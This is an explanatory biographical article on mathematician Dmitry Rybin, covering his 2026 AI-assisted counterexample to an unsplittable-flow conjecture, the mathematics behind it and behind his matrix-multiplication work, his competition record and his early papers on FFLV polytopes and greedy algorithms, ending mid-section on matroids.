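# Dmitry Rybin's background and earlier work before the July 2026 counterexample

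## The July 2026 result and the ideas needed to follow Rybin's work

Dmitry Rybin is a Russian mathematician who works on optimisation and on using machine learning to find new algorithms. On 22 July 2026 he posted on X a counterexample to the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, a claim about the cost of sending goods through a network whole instead of in parts. The counterexample is a network of seven points and nine one-way links, small enough to check by hand. Rybin also shared the chat in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Pro had found it after four prompts. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans published the theorem behind the conjecture in 1999, and Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, trace the conjecture to a personal communication from Goemans in January 2000. As late as October 2025, Swamy, Traub and colleagues (2025), in *Unsplittable Cost Flows from Unweighted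 Error-Bounded Variants*, reported only limited progress on it. Within sixteen days of Rybin's post, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture*, had verified the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle.

Rybin grew up in Nizhny Tagil, took a mathematics degree at HSE University in Moscow in 2021 and then moved to China, where he received a doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, in mid-2026. Nearly all of this comes from Rybin himself. His January 2026 homepage lists his papers, prizes and talks, and after the counterexample he gave an interview to HSE's news service, *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*. HSE can confirm his degree there, and his papers are public, but his account of his early years and of how he came to particular problems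 has little support beyond his word.

### Sending goods split or whole

Goods travel from a warehouse to several customers over a network of one-way links. Each customer's demand is the amount of goods they want, and each link has a fixed fee per unit carried. The load on a link is the total amount that passes over it. A fractional flow may split a shipment across several routes, while an unsplittable flow must send each shipment along a single route.

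Ge and colleagues define a fractional flow as one that assigns to every route p of customer i an amount f(i, p) of zero or more, with each customer's amounts adding up to that customer's demand d(i). The flow is unsplittable if, for every customer, a single route carries all of d(i). An unsplittable flow is therefore a special kind of fractional flow, and it is harder to find. Freight planners often compute a fractional plan first, because computers handle that problem well, and then have to turn it into a plan that lorries can carry out.

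Suppose a single customer wants 10 tonnes of goods, which can be sent by two roads. The northern road costs 1 per tonne and the southern road costs 3. Sending 6 tonnes by the northern road and 4 by the southern costs 6 + 12 = 18. Sending the whole shipment by one road costs 10 by the northern or 30 by the southern. The northern road is cheaper than the split, but it then carries 10 tonnes instead of 6, an overload of 4.

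Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved that any fractional flow can be turned into an unsplittable flow that adds no more than the largest single demand to the load on any link. In the example, this allows 10 extra tonnes on each road, so both ways of sending the shipment whole are acceptable. Goemans then conjectured that there is always an unsplittable flow within this limit that costs no more than the fractional flow.

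With one customer the conjecture is easy to prove. The split flow sends 60% of the goods north and 40% south, so its cost is the weighted average of the two whole-routing costs, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18. An average cannot be lower than every number in it, so at least one whole routing costs 18 or less. The same argument works for many customers, as long as the fractional flow is an average of whole routings that respect the allowance. It fails if the allowance rules out too many of the cheap combinations. It was an open question whether that could ever happen with an allowance equal to the largest demand.

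### Linear constraints, polytopes and lattice points

Much of Rybin's work, including work unrelated to roads, uses the geometry behind that failure. A linear constraint is an inequality such as x + y ≤ 2, in which each unknown is multiplied only by a fixed number. The inequality xy ≤ 2 is not linear because it multiplies two unknowns together. The constraints x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 2 together define a triangle in the plane, with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear constraints. A cube is a polytope in three dimensions, and the same definition applies with hundreds of unknowns.

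The lattice points of a polytope are the points in it whose coordinates are all whole numbers. The triangle's six lattice points are its three corners and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The earliest preprint on Rybin's homepage, from 2021, is about polytopes that arise in the theory of Lie algebras, a branch of algebra.

In optimisation, lattice points represent the solutions that can be carried out. Suppose x and y are the numbers of lorries on two routes, and the profit is x + y. A linear objective reaches its best value at some corner of the polytope, and every corner of this triangle is a lattice point, so allowing half-lorries would not increase the maximum profit. If the last constraint is tightened to x + y ≤ 1.5, two of the corners move to (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and only three lattice points remain. The best fractional profit is then 1.5, while the best whole-number profit is 1.

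One might object that 1.5 was a silly limit to set for whole lorries, and that rounding it down to 1 closes the gap. That is true, but gaps also arise where every number in the constraints is sensible. Suppose three customers each have a free road and a toll road, with a toll of 1 for a whole shipment. The free roads share bottlenecks, so that no two whole shipments can both go free. Write y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the share of each shipment that travels free. The shares lie between 0 and 1, and the bottlenecks give

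- y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1
- y₁ + y₃ ≤ 1
- y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1

If shipments must stay whole, the carrier can send only one of them free and pays two tolls. If they can be split, the carrier can send half of each shipment free, which fills each bottleneck to capacity, and pay three half-tolls, or 1.5 tolls in total. No split does better, because the three constraints add up to 2(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) ≤ 3, so at most 1.5 shipments' worth of goods can avoid the toll.

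The polytope in this example has four lattice points, (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any average of these points satisfies y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1, but (½, ½, ½) does not. The cheap fractional solution is therefore not an average of whole solutions, and the argument that settled the one-customer case does not apply. All three conflicts are necessary. If customers 1 and 3 could both go free, the carrier would send those two shipments whole and pay a single toll, with no reason to split any shipment.

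Ge and colleagues found this triangle of conflicts at the centre of Rybin's counterexample. There, the limit on overload rules out the pairs, while in the toy example fixed bottlenecks do, but the geometry is the same. They call the region of all averages of the permitted whole routings the conflict polytope, and a counterexample needs a fractional flow outside it. Larger rings of conflicts have the same property. If five customers form a circle and neighbours cannot both avoid the toll, at most two whole shipments can avoid it, but sending half of each shipment toll-free gives a total of 2.5. Afrasyab (2026), in *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, built flow networks around such rings, but the resulting gaps occur only under a tighter overload allowance than the one in the conjecture.

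A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, like the toll example when each share has to be 0 or 1. Branch and bound, the usual solution method according to *TreeDQN* (2023), divides the problem into smaller ones and drops the whole-number requirement in each to get a lower bound on its minimum value. In the toll example, this bound would be 1.5, while the true minimum is 2.

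### Why people count multiplications

Rybin's other main subject before 2026 was matrix multiplication. If A is the 2×2 matrix with rows (a₁, a₂) and (a₃, a₄), and B is the 2×2 matrix with rows (b₁, b₂) and (b₃, b₄), the standard method computes each of the four entries of AB as a sum of two products. For instance, the top left entry is a₁b₁ + a₂b₃. This takes 8 multiplications and 4 additions in total.

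Whether an algorithm saves multiplications or additions hardly matters when the entries are single numbers, but it matters a great deal when they are themselves matrices. A 200×200 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of 100×100 blocks, and the same formulas hold with blocks in place of numbers. Adding two blocks takes 10,000 additions. Multiplying them by the school method takes 1,000,000 multiplications and nearly as many additions, so one block product takes about as many operations as 200 block additions, and the ratio grows with the size of the block. Replacing one block multiplication with a dozen block additions therefore saves far more operations than it adds.

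Volker Strassen found such an exchange in 1969. Rybin (2025), in *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication*, writes out the seven products:

- M₁ = (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄)
- M₂ = (a₃ + a₄)b₁
- M₃ = a₁(b₂ − b₄)
- M₄ = a₄(b₃ − b₁)
- M₅ = (a₁ + a₂)b₄
- M₆ = (a₃ − a₁)(b₁ + b₂)
- M₇ = (a₂ − a₄)(b₃ + b₄)

The top row of AB is then M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ and M₃ + M₅, and the bottom row is M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. The top right entry, M₃ + M₅, expands to a₁b₂ − a₁b₄ + a₁b₄ + a₂b₄. The middle terms cancel, leaving a₁b₂ + a₂b₄, as in the school method. As a numerical check, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30, so the top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which equals 1×5 + 2×7.

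The scheme needs 18 additions and subtractions, compared with 4 for the school method. A single round of it uses fewer operations in total once the blocks are 8×8 or larger. On real machines the threshold is higher, because moving data also takes time.

In each of the seven products, the entries of A stand on the left and those of B on the right, and verifying the scheme never requires swapping them. The scheme therefore also works when the entries are blocks, even though the matrix products AB and BA generally differ. This lets the algorithm compute each of the seven smaller products by applying itself again, a step known as a recursive call. Multiplying 4×4 matrices takes seven products of 2×2 blocks with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total, against 64 for the school method. Each doubling of the size multiplies the count by 7 instead of 8, so matrices of size n = 2ᵏ take 7ᵏ multiplications.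 Since k is log₂ n, this equals n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.807, compared with n³ for the school method. At n = 1,024, the counts are roughly 282 million and 1,074 million.

The total number of operations still grows like n^2.807 when the extra additions are counted. Each time the block size is halved, adding two blocks takes a quarter as many operations, but there are seven times as many products to process, so most of the operations occur at the smallest blocks.

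### Rank and the exponent

The rank of a matrix product AB is the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute it. Each one may multiply any sum of multiples of entries of A by any sum of multiples of entries of B, and additions are not counted. Strassen's seven products show that the rank of the 2×2 product is at most 7. Other mathematicians soon proved that 6 is impossible, so the rank is exactly 7.

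Proving that the rank is at most 7 requires only seven suitable products, which a reader can check by expanding brackets, while proving that it is at least 7 requires ruling out every possible list of six. A fast algorithm is like a counterexample to a conjecture, since finding one may take a very long search but checking it is quick. Problems of this type suit computer search well because a computer can reject a wrong answer quickly.

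Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, recounts Strassen's observation that if r multiplications suffice for m×m matrices, then recursion multiplies n×n matrices in about n^(log r / log m) operations. A scheme for 3×3 matrices would have to use at most 21 products to beat Strassen's scheme, because log 21 / log 3 is about 2.771, while 22 products would give 2.814.

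The exponent of matrix multiplication is the limit to how far this power can be lowered. Between 1990 and 2026 researchers lowered the best upper bound only from 2.3755 to about 2.3712. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for matrices of complex numbers. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended the result to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. These results supersede the bound of 2.3713 that Rybin gave as the best known in September 2025. On 24 November OpenAI released a preprint whose title gives 9/4 as the exact value. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a partial machine-checked proof came with it. If the whole argument holds, the old conjecture Rybin mentions, that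 the exponent is 2, is false.

None of this makes Rybin's algorithms obsolete, since they were not designed to lower the exponent. The constructions behind the record exponents save operations only for matrices too large to be practical. Rybin aimed to cut a fixed percentage of the operations, about 10% according to his homepage, in specific matrix products that are common in computing.

He says he found those algorithms with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding choices that lead to better results, without showing it the right answers. In a search for matrix algorithms, the program might choose which products to compute and earn a higher reward for using fewer.

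## Nizhny Tagil, mathematics competitions and HSE University, to 2021

Rybin came to machine learning only after his first degree. Until 2021 he studied pure mathematics, and his public record from those years is mostly competition results. Official lists confirm the most important ones, but several others appear only on his homepage.

### School in the Urals

Nizhny Tagil is an industrial city in the Sverdlovsk region of the Urals. Rybin says on his homepage that he entered the national mathematics olympiad at 16, moved to Moscow at 17, won an international prize at 19, and at 21 published his first preprint and began a doctorate. These ages fit the dates elsewhere on the page if he was born between autumn 1999 and spring 2000.

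He also writes that he first learned of the national olympiad at 16. Taken literally, this means he finished near the top well under a year after hearing of it. Pupils have to qualify through earlier rounds that start in the autumn, so he probably prepared for longer than this suggests.

He spent his last school years at the lyceum of the Ural Federal University in Yekaterinburg, the regional capital. The university runs this selective school under the name Specialised Educational and Scientific Centre. *UrFU Lyceum In The Top 10 In The Number Of Graduates*, a university announcement published in India Education Diary, ranks the lyceum eighth in Russia and first in the Urals by the number of graduates who entered leading universities, in a rating of 300 schools. Twelve of its graduates scored 100 points in a state examination that year.

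Russian pupils take the Unified State Examination at the end of school. Each subject is marked out of 100, and universities admit most applicants on their total. Rybin told HSE University that he scored 300 points over three subjects, the maximum. He does not name the subjects, but one was presumably Russian, which every school-leaver has to take. According to a Russian summary of the results, *100 баллов на ЕГЭ чаще других получают участники экзамена по литературе*, about 0.7% of candidates score 100 points, or about 5,000 people in 2017, the year he finished school. Three perfect marks must be much rarer, but it is hard to estimate by how much, because a pupil who excels in one subject is more likely to excel in the others.

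### The national olympiad and the 2016 training camp

The All-Russian Olympiad of School Students is a national contest with a separate final for each school subject. Pupils qualify for a final by scoring enough points in the earlier rounds. In 2016 only 34 pupils from the neighbouring Tyumen region qualified across all subjects, according to the region's institute for teacher training, TOGIRRO (2016). The finals took place in twelve cities between 21 March and 29 April, which is consistent with the April 2016 date on Rybin's homepage.

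On his homepage, Rybin describes his result in mathematics as "top 6" in the biography and "top 5" in the list of awards. Both can be true, but he never gives an exact place. The mathematics final ranks each school year separately, and Rybin still had a year of school left, so his ranking was presumably within his year group and not the whole contest.

In June 2016, again by his own account, he attended the camp at which Russia prepares candidates for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is the world championship for school pupils, and each country sends up to six contestants, who work on six problems worth seven points each. Rybin calls himself a "candidate" for the team, and he was not one of its six members. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2016 lists them as Grigorii Iurgin, Ruslan Salimov, Ivan Frolov, Pavel Gubkin, Nikita Karagodin and Georgii Veprev. They won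 four gold medals, a silver and a bronze, and Russia came seventh.

Rybin lists two more medals from his last school year, both dated February 2017. One is a silver at the International Zhautykov Olympiad, a contest in Kazakhstan with sections for mathematics, physics and computer science. The other, a bronze in a Russian team olympiad in computer science, is the earliest sign in his record of an interest in computing.

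### The HSE Faculty of Mathematics

Rybin says he chose the Faculty of Mathematics at HSE University on the advice of friends. He does not say how he was admitted. He may not have needed his 300 points, because HSE takes prize-winners from the national finals without entrance examinations. Its Faculty of Computer Science alone admitted 232 students this way in 2025 (*Winners of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics Enrol at HSE*, 2025).

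The faculty had admitted its first students only in 2008, but it was already drawing many of the country's best young competitors. Roman Karasev coached the team of a rival, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). In MIPT's trip report *Поездка сборной МФТИ на олимпиаду IMC* (2019), he credited HSE and Saint Petersburg State University with building modern courses and strong research in pure mathematics. This let them have research mathematicians teach first- and second-year students, which in turn attracted olympiad winners. MIPT's own team that year had no former IMO contestant, since hardly any were enrolling there.

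Rybin gave a similar account to HSE University's news service. He said he used to arrive at 11 am, when lectures began, and stay until midnight, when Dmitry Kaledin's last seminars ended. He called the faculty a place where a student can listen to world-renowned researchers for whole days. Karasev's account carries more weight, since a graduate could be expected to praise his old faculty to its own news service, but Rybin's description is specific enough to be believable.

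Besides Kaledin, who works in algebraic geometry, Rybin thanks Valery Gritsenko and Boris Feigin. Gritsenko heads the faculty's International Laboratory for Mirror Symmetry and Automorphic Forms, according to HSE University's *Our Subject Is Absolute Truth in the Literal Sense*. Feigin is known for work on representing infinite-dimensional Lie algebras, a type of algebraic structure, by matrices. Rybin writes that he did research under Gritsenko and Feigin in two branches of algebra (homological algebra and representation theory), combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements) and mathematical physics. Of these fields, only combinatorics is close to the problem of routing goods through a network, and neither teacher specialises in optimisation.

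### The 2019 International Mathematics Competition

Rybin's best-documented result is from the 2019 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), held in the summer after his third year at HSE. The IMC is open to students who have completed one to four years of university and are no older than 23. The organisers' page, International Mathematics Competition (2019), lists its subjects as algebra, real and complex analysis, geometry and combinatorics. University College London ran the 2019 contest, and the American University in Bulgaria hosted it in Blagoevgrad from 28 July to 3 August.

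Contestants had two rounds of five problems. Each was worth up to ten points, as HSE explained in *HSE Students at the International Mathematics Competition* (2015), so a perfect score was 100. MIPT estimated that only 10 to 20 students in the world could solve all ten problems.

An easier problem of the type asks for the value of an infinite product. For every whole number n from 3 upwards, take the fraction (n³ + 3n)² / (n⁶ − 64), and multiply all these fractions together. Computing the first few terms does not reveal the exact answer. The way in is to factor both parts of the fraction:

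- the numerator is n² (n² + 3)²
- the denominator is (n − 2)(n + 2) ((n − 1)² + 3) ((n + 1)² + 3)

The factors in the denominator are those in the numerator with n shifted up or down by one or two, so nearly everything cancels against neighbouring terms. The factors n², n − 2 and n + 2 leave 6 and the remaining factors leave 12/7, so the product is 72/7. After spotting the factorisation, a contestant needs only a few more minutes, but without it the problem can take hours.

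The organisers' slides from the closing ceremony, International Mathematics Competition's *IMC 2019 Final Ceremony* (2019), confirm Rybin's prize. They name five winners of the Grand First Prize, the highest category: Christian Bernert of Göttingen, Stanislav Krymskii of Saint Petersburg, Noam Ta Shma of the Israeli team, Rybin, and Oleksandr Tytchenko of Odessa. HSE also reported, in *HSE Students Take 3rd Place at International Mathematics Competition for University Students* (2019), that he was among the top five of 360 participants. (HSE's article has the contest starting on 28 June, a month too early.)

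Neither source gives Rybin's score, but the team results show that it was at least 75. According to MIPT, a team's total is the sum of its three best scores plus the average of all its members' scores. HSE's six students averaged 58.67 and the team's total was 283.67, so its three best scores added up to 225, an average of 75. Rybin was the only one of the six to win a Grand First Prize, so his score was the highest. The best student from MIPT scored 60, and 50 was enough for a First Prize, the category below Rybin's.

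His exact place is less certain. The slides seem to run from the lowest score to the highest, since MIPT's four First Prize winners appear with scores of 50, 56, 59 and 60, in that order. If the same order holds for the last five names, Rybin came second or shared second place.

HSE finished third in the team contest, behind Israel and the University of Bonn, which beat it by 0.16 points. It was the best Russian team, and HSE's Moscow campus had never done better. Fourth-placed Cambridge had a higher average than HSE, 60.67 against 58.67, but its three best students scored a total of 214 points against 225 for HSE's. The team formula gives more weight to a few very high scores, and Rybin had one of them. Georgii Veprev of Saint Petersburg State University, presumably the Veprev who had made the 2016 school team when Rybin did not, took a Second Prize.

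On his homepage, Rybin writes that at 19 he "won International Math Olympiad" at university level. An English-speaking reader could easily mistake this for the IMO, the school contest for which he had missed the team. The wording is probably a matter of translation, since Russian uses *olimpiada* for academic contests in general. MIPT's report also calls the IMC an olympiad, and the awards list on Rybin's page correctly says "Grand First Prize, IMC". "Won" is harder to justify, because five people received the prize and he was probably not first among them.

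### Mentors and short bursts of work

During his student years, Rybin attended a meeting between school-leavers with top examination results and the President of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He asked whether the Academy could pair talented students with mentors from its membership. HSE University's interviewer mentions the meeting in a question, but gives neither its date nor the president's answer. Rybin's invitation lends some support to his claim about his examination marks.

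Asked why mentors mattered so much to him, Rybin told the interviewer that a good one can speed up a student's progress "hundreds of times over". His conviction is understandable, since he had moved from an industrial city to a specialised lyceum and then to a faculty where he could spend thirteen hours a day around researchers. He also praised the Russian tradition of individual teaching, citing the mathematician Nikolay Konstantinov's system, in which each pupil gets a personal set of problems and goes through the solutions with the teacher. He does not say whether anyone taught him this way.

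Rybin told HSE that his greatest strength is concentrating intensely on one problem for a short time. This helped him in contests and state examinations, but he described research as "a marathon rather than a sprint" and said that getting used to that was the hardest part of his doctorate.

The contests reward exactly the ability he describes, but he does not mention that their problems, unlike open research problems, are known to be solvable. At the IMC, a jury chooses the problems from proposals submitted in advance, and contestants can rely on each one having a solution that a student can find and write down within the round. An open conjecture, such as the one about network flows that he first came across in 2020, may be true or false, and known methods may not be enough to settle it. A Grand First Prize is therefore good evidence that Rybin is quick and inventive and can tell a correct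 argument from a wrong one, but much weaker evidence that he could choose a worthwhile open problem or stay with it for years.

### The degree and the missing thesis

Rybin says he graduated summa cum laude, but he gives no title for a bachelor's thesis on his homepage or in the interview. A news report from the day after the counterexample, Life.ru's *Математик из Нижнего Тагила опроверг с ChatGPT гипотезу 30-летней давности* (2026), links to HSE's register of diplomas in a sentence about the conjecture, as if the problem had become known from there. This is weak evidence that he wrote his thesis on the conjecture, because the link leads to the register as a whole and the report names no thesis. The research that Rybin says he did at HSE was mostly in algebra and mathematical physics, which also makes a thesis on the conjecture seem less likely.

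Rybin was still competing in August 2021, when he received an honourable mention in the online Alibaba Global Mathematics Competition. He says he placed in the top 30 of 40,000 entrants. His first preprint, *FFLV polytopes for odd symplectic Lie algebras* (Rybin, 2021), followed in October and is in representation theory, which he had learned in Moscow.

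## Two papers written alone: representation theory and greedy algorithms

Two of the six papers on Rybin's homepage have no co-author. One, an October 2021 preprint, is about polytopes whose lattice points correspond to the building blocks of an algebraic structure. The other, published in *Discrete Optimization* in January 2024, is about when choosing objects greedily, by taking the best available one at each step, gives the best possible result. Both papers concern discrete solutions of counting or optimisation problems, as does the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture. So does much of mathematics, so the similarity is no evidence that either paper led to the counterexample.

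### What a representation is

For the purposes of the 2021 preprint, a Lie algebra is a set of square matrices that contains A + B, every multiple of A, and AB − BA whenever it contains A and B. Such sets describe symmetry. For example, the Lie algebra of the rotations consists of the matrices for infinitely small turns.

A representation lets the same symmetries act on another space. It replaces each matrix A with a matrix ρ(A), possibly of a different size, so that sums go to sums and AB − BA goes to ρ(A)ρ(B) − ρ(B)ρ(A). For example, a Lie algebra of 5×5 matrices acts on vectors with five coordinates by ordinary multiplication, which is one representation. The matrices also act on pairs of vectors, written u∧v, where swapping the two vectors changes the sign, so v∧u = −u∧v and u∧u = 0. A matrix A turns u∧v into Au∧v + u∧Av, much like the product rule in calculus. The five basic vectors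 e₁, …, e₅ form ten pairs, so this second representation has dimension 10.

The dimension is the number of vectors in a basis, a list of vectors that combine to give every vector of the space in exactly one way. A basis for ten dimensions is easy to write down, but representations quickly grow to thousands of dimensions, and finding a basis then requires a rule. A common approach starts from a single vector, the highest weight vector, and repeatedly applies "lowering" matrices from the algebra. The resulting vectors span the whole representation, but most are combinations of others, so there are far too many to form a basis.

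A polytope can specify which products to keep. Each lattice point in the polytope corresponds to one product, and its coordinates give the number of times to apply each lowering matrix. These polytopes are called FFLV polytopes, after Evgeny Feigin, Ghislain Fourier, Peter Littelmann and Ernest Vinberg. Vinberg conjectured such a rule in a 2005 talk, and the other three proved it in 2011 for two standard families of Lie algebras. *Vertices of FFLV polytopes* (Feigin and Makhlin, 2016) explains that the number of lattice points equals the dimension of the representation.

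### Symplectic algebras with an odd coordinate

One of those two families is the symplectic algebras, which preserve a way of pairing coordinates. In four dimensions, the formula

β(x, y) = x₁y₃ − x₃y₁ + x₂y₄ − x₄y₂

pairs the first coordinate with the third and the second with the fourth. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping x and y changes the sign. The symplectic algebra sp₄ consists of the 4×4 matrices A for which β(Ax, y) + β(x, Ay) = 0 for all x and y. It has dimension 10.

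Any skew-symmetric form on a space of odd dimension, such as five, has at least one direction that pairs to zero with every vector, and a form of maximal rank has only one. In 1988 Robert Proctor proposed studying the symmetries of such forms despite this degeneracy. Following Proctor, Rybin defines the odd symplectic group as the group of invertible matrices that preserve a skew-symmetric form of maximal rank on a space of dimension 2n + 1. Its Lie algebra is the odd symplectic Lie algebra sp₂ₙ₊₁.

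A matrix in sp₅ has a 4×4 block from sp₄, four free numbers below it in the last row, and one more free number in the bottom right corner. The rest of the last column is zero, so sp₅ has dimension 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. Some of these matrices send e₁ to e₅, but all of them send e₅ to a multiple of itself. The line through e₅ is therefore a one-dimensional representation inside the five-dimensional one, but the space does not split into that line and a separate four-dimensional representation. This makes the five-dimensional representation indecomposable but not irreducible, which cannot happen for sp₄, because its finite-dimensional representations always split into irreducible ones.

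Proctor built his representations from trace-free combinations. For pairs, this means the values of β must add up to zero. Of the ten basic pairs, only e₁∧e₃ and e₂∧e₄ have a non-zero value (1 in both cases), so being trace-free is a single linear condition, which reduces the dimension from 10 to 9.

### The polytope for sp₅

Two whole numbers m₁ and m₂ label the representations of sp₅ in the preprint. The polytope has six coordinates, one for each lowering matrix. With single indices in place of Rybin's double ones, the matrices act on e₁ and e₂ as follows:

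| Coordinate | Effect on e₁ | Effect on e₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | e₂ | 0 |
| s₂ | e₅ | 0 |
| s₃ | e₄ | e₃ |
| s₄ | e₃ | 0 |
| s₅ | 0 | e₅ |
| s₆ | 0 | e₄ |

The matrices for s₂ and s₅ are the new ones, since they lead to the unpaired vector e₅. All six coordinates must be at least zero, and they must satisfy

- s₁ ≤ m₁
- s₅ ≤ m₂
- s₅ + s₆ ≤ m₂
- s₁ + s₂ + s₅ ≤ m₁ + m₂
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ m₁ + m₂
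- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₆ ≤ m₁ + m₂
- s₁ + s₂ + s₅ + s₆ ≤ m₁ + m₂

(The second and fourth follow from the others, because no coordinate is negative.)

For the first fundamental weight, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0. The third inequality then makes s₅ and s₆ zero, and the fifth allows at most one of the remaining four coordinates to be 1. That leaves the origin and four other lattice points. Starting from e₁, these five points give e₁, e₂, e₅, e₄ and e₃, a basis of the five-dimensional space.

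The second fundamental weight, m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1, is more interesting. Now s₁ is zero, and the starting vector is e₁∧e₂. Each of the other five coordinates can be 1 by itself. Two of them can be 1 together only if no inequality contains both, which leaves the combinations s₃ with s₅, s₄ with s₅, and s₄ with s₆. No three fit together. With the origin this makes 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 points:

| Coordinates equal to 1 | Resulting vector |
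| --- | --- |
| none | e₁∧e₂ |
| s₂ | e₅∧e₂ |
| s₃ | e₄∧e₂ + e₁∧e₃ |
| s₄ | e₃∧e₂ |
| s₅ | e₁∧e₅ |
| s₆ | e₁∧e₄ |
| s₃ and s₅ | e₄∧e₅ |
| s₄ and s₅ | e₃∧e₅ |
| s₄ and s₆ | e₃∧e₄ |

Eight of the nine are basic pairs, up to sign. The ninth combines e₁∧e₃ with e₄∧e₂, whose β values cancel (1 − 1 = 0). The nine vectors therefore form a basis of the trace-free space. Proctor's branching rule, which describes how a representation of sp₅ breaks up when only sp₄ acts, gives 9 = 5 + 4. This matches the table, where five of the vectors do not contain e₅ and four do.

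Products outside the polytope add nothing new. For example, s₃ = 2 violates the fifth inequality, and applying the corresponding matrix twice to e₁∧e₂ gives 2e₄∧e₃, which is −2 times the last vector in the table.

The inequalities resemble the bottlenecks in the toll example, but each bottleneck limited only two shipments, so it was possible to send half of each. Here a single inequality, s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 1, limits three conflicting coordinates at once, so they cannot all be ½. A theorem of Richard Stanley on polytopes of this kind, which Feigin and Makhlin also use for another family, implies that every corner of this polytope is a lattice point. The polytope in Rybin's worked example therefore lacks the gap between fractional and whole solutions that the 2026 counterexample depends on.

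### Three theorems

Rybin proves three theorems about these polytopes, for every n and every choice of whole-number labels m₁, …, mₙ.

According to the first theorem, the lattice points give a basis of the representation, as in the tables above, and also of its graded version. The graded version sorts vectors by the number of lowering steps needed to reach them and, at each level, ignores anything that fewer steps can reach. In this version, the order of the steps no longer matters. As a corollary, the lattice points give the number of new dimensions at each level. In the nine-dimensional example, one vector needs no steps, five need one step and three need two.

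The second theorem is about the tensor product of two spaces, which consists of all combinations of products u⊗v, with u from the first space and v from the second. In the tensor product of the graded versions of two representations, applying the lowering matrices to the product of the highest weight vectors generates a copy of the graded representation whose labels are the sums of the original labels.

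The third theorem is the counterpart for polytopes. Rybin shows that adding each lattice point of one of these polytopes to each lattice point of another gives exactly the lattice points of the polytope with the summed labels. This set of pairwise sums is called the Minkowski sum.

The sum of the two fundamental weights illustrates both theorems. Pairing the 5 points of one polytope with the 9 of the other gives 45 sums, but some coincide. For instance, the point with s₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere arises in two ways, because either polytope can supply the 1. Counting the lattice points for m₁ = m₂ = 1 directly gives 35, which matches the dimension from the branching rule, 4 + 5 + 10 + 16. The copy in the second theorem therefore has dimension 35, while the whole tensor product has dimension 45.

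### How much of this was new

In the preprint, Rybin fairly describes his contribution as a "translation" of the known results for the even symplectic algebras to the odd ones. Proctor's work, together with a 2011 paper by Federico Ardila, Thomas Bliem and Dido Salazar, already implied that the number of lattice points equals the dimension of the representation. The 2011 paper matched the lattice points of FFLV-type polytopes one to one with those of an older family. Rybin still had to prove that the vectors produced by the lattice points span the representation, which makes them a basis because their number equals the dimension.

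For this step Rybin adapts the 2011 argument of Feigin, Fourier and Littelmann. The argument starts with a power of one lowering matrix high enough to give zero, then applies a long string of differential operators to it. This gives an equation that expresses a product outside the polytope in terms of products that come earlier in a fixed ordering. Repeating this must eventually lead back into the polytope. The odd case needs one extra operator in the string to deal with the unpaired vector. Rybin underlines this operator in his formula and says it is the only difference from the earlier formula.

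The proof of the third theorem takes only a few lines. Rybin observes that the polytope for sp₂ₙ₊₁ is a slice of the known polytope for sp₂ₙ₊₂, with n + 1 of its coordinates set to zero. The even case implies that every lattice point in the slice is a sum of two lattice points of the larger polytopes. Because no coordinate is negative, two coordinates that add to zero must both be zero, so the two points also lie in the slices.

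His version of the argument also recovers the old theorem when the new coordinates are set to zero. He calls this a slight generalisation. The preprint is careful, technical work, but it extends an existing method rather than introducing a new one. His homepage still listed it as a preprint in January 2026.

Rybin wrote the preprint alone, but he thanks Evgeny Feigin, the first F in FFLV, for "discussions and directions", so he evidently had guidance from one of the people who created the subject. Boris Feigin, whom Rybin names as one of his research supervisors in Moscow, is a different person. The paper also dates from Rybin's Moscow period, since he gives HSE's laboratory for mirror symmetry as his address and acknowledges its support.

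### When choosing greedily works

A greedy algorithm builds a solution step by step and never reconsiders a step. Kun (2014), in *When greedy algorithms are perfect*, sums up the rule as "pick what looks best". For example, a traveller who always goes to the nearest unvisited place may end up with a long journey home.

For some problems the greedy choice is always right. Suppose a company wants to connect four towns by cable as cheaply as possible. The possible links cost 1 for A–B, 2 for B–C, 3 for A–C, 4 for C–D and 5 for B–D. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any that would close a loop. It takes A–B and B–C, skips A–C because those towns are already connected, and takes C–D, for a total of 7, the lowest possible.

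The general reason is a structure called a matroid, which *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) credits to Hassler Whitney's work of 1935. A matroid is a family of permitted sets of objects with two properties. Removing objects from a permitted set leaves a permitted set. If one permitted set is smaller than another, some object from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another permitted set. Sets of cables that form no loops have both properties.

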